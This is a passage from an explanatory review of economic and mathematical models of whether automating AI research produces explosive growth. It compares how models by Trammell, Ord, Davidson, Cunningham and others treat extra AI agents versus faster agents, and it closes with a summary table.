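Suppose a laboratory starts with 1,000 AI researchers and could make good use of 64,000. The number of researchers grows tenfold each year, while the number it can use doubles. After two years it has 100,000 researchers and can use all of them. After three years it has a million but can use only 512,000. From then on, its effective workforce only doubles each year. Until the third year, nobody could tell from its records that a limit was approaching.

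For the same reason, past progress may be a poor guide. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, so nobody has had to find out how fast the ceiling can rise. Once AI does the research, three cases are possible.

- If parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as effective research effort grows, the ceiling never matters and the usual models are right.
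- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, but later and less steeply.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress faster, but it does not keep accelerating.

An $r$ below 1 therefore still rules out an explosion with fixed computing power, but an $r$ above 1 no longer guarantees one. AI could also speed up research in ways other than adding more agents. Each agent could become more capable, and Trammell notes that AI researchers would presumably not leave to start rival companies, which some economic models suggest could help a great deal.

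Trammell suggests an experiment to measure the ceiling. Researchers would give increasingly large groups of agents the same problem and the same amount of time. The problem could be making NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, train more efficiently. The researchers would find the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work or get in each other's way, then measure how far better tools raise it. In historical data, problems get harder as research progresses, which distorts comparisons, but here every group would start from the same place. Training in teamwork has already raised one small model's limit to at least ten subagents, but forecasters need to know whether it can raise the limit to thousands.

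The history of improvements to such a program could also help. If two improvements work just as well separately, people could have found them at the same time. If each improvement helps only on top of the previous one, extra agents would probably not have found them much sooner.

The experiment would cover only one kind of research. A small model trains quickly, so agents can test an idea soon after they have it. For a large model, a single experiment may take weeks, and the maximum number of useful agents could be much lower.

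### How long one round takes

Most of these models use equations in which progress feeds back continuously. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out that real improvement comes in rounds. Somebody has to design a better system, build it and put it to work before it can help design the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

In the continuous models, progress that keeps accelerating usually reaches infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. With rounds of a fixed length this is impossible, because only a finite number of rounds fit into any period and each adds a finite amount. A singularity requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so their lengths $T_1, T_2, \dots$ must have a finite sum:

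$$T_1+T_2+T_3+\cdots<\infty.$$

If successive rounds take 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛ of a year, and so on, they add up to two years, so even a small gain in each round can be enough for a singularity. Enormous gains are not enough if the rounds shrink too slowly. For example, rounds of 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year, and so on, add up to infinity.

This makes the speed of agents different in kind from their number. More agents can increase what a round achieves, but they shorten it only if they can divide its work. In 1985, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff imagined AIs that double the speed of computers in two years, then in one year, then in six months, and so on, which leads to a singularity after four years. If every round took at least a month, the first five would take almost four years in total. Speed would then double every month, which is ordinary exponential growth but would still make computers about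 4,000 times as fast each year.

Ord expects something like this because rounds vary widely in length. Changing the instructions and tools around a model can take seconds, while developing a new way of making chips can take decades. The short rounds improve only a small part of the system and soon stop producing gains. Progress might therefore accelerate while the rounds get shorter, then grow exponentially at a much higher rate, and finally level off.

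*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models feedback loops that run through the whole economy. In the model, discoveries in one sector make research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In one simulation, automating all software research and 5 per cent of research in other sectors led to a singularity within six years.

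Connecting sectors matters because most would not accelerate alone. The American figures on productivity and research effort imply an $r$ of about 0.27, compared with 1.4 for computer vision. Ord notes that Davidson and colleagues measure AI progress by efficiency, so their model describes a rapidly growing workforce of AIs that don't become more intelligent. He regards this as a lower bound, since the AIs' research could also make them more intelligent. A minimum generation time, however, would prevent the singularity, though not necessarily very fast growth.

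Ord also argues that nobody can confirm or rule out a singularity from measurements over a limited period, because the returns may change later. This limitation applies to the most direct estimate so far, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). The paper measures the strength of a feedback loop by multiplying the marginal returns along it. For example, if a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms raises AI capabilities by 0.5 per cent, and a 1 per cent rise in capabilities speeds up the discovery of better algorithms by 0.8 per cent, the loop has a strength of 0.4. Progress accelerates by itself if the loop's strength plus the direct effect of existing algorithms on finding new ones is more than 1.

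Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration only if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of AI ability, made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Their rough estimate since the launch of coding agents is 9 per cent per point, and they think it has been rising. This suggests that progress had not yet reached the threshold. If the figure keeps rising, it could soon cross the threshold, though a shortage of people, data or computing power could later push it back down.

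The table compares how the models treat extra agents and extra speed. Several of them combine the two into a single quantity, so they can't show which a laboratory should buy.

| Model | What extra agents do | What extra speed does | What would change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Add little among people, perhaps more among AIs that share skills | Lets discoveries follow each other sooner, until equipment is the limit | Knowing why science gains so little from extra people |
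| Greenblatt and Lifland | 50 times as many make progress about 3 times as fast | Adds more than numbers do | How long researchers wait for experiments |
| Davidson and Houlden | 30 times as many make progress 2.8 times as fast | 30 times the speed makes progress 5.5 times as fast | Whether $r$ is above 1 |
| Tadepalli | Help only with tasks that AI can do | Counted together with numbers | The rate of efficiency progress; limits on experiments |
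| AI Futures Project | Add much less without good research taste | Counted together with numbers in the AI 2027 estimate | How soon AI gains coding skill and taste |
| Trammell | Help up to a ceiling, then add nothing | Faster chips shorten experiments | How fast parallelisation technology improves |
| Ord | Mostly increase the gain from each round | Shortens rounds, which a singularity requires | The shortest possible round |
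| Davidson and colleagues | Strengthen loops between sectors | Counted together with numbers | Diminishing returns; how fast automation spreads |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Help until people, data or computing power run short | Counted as part of AI capabilities | How much better AI raises research productivity |
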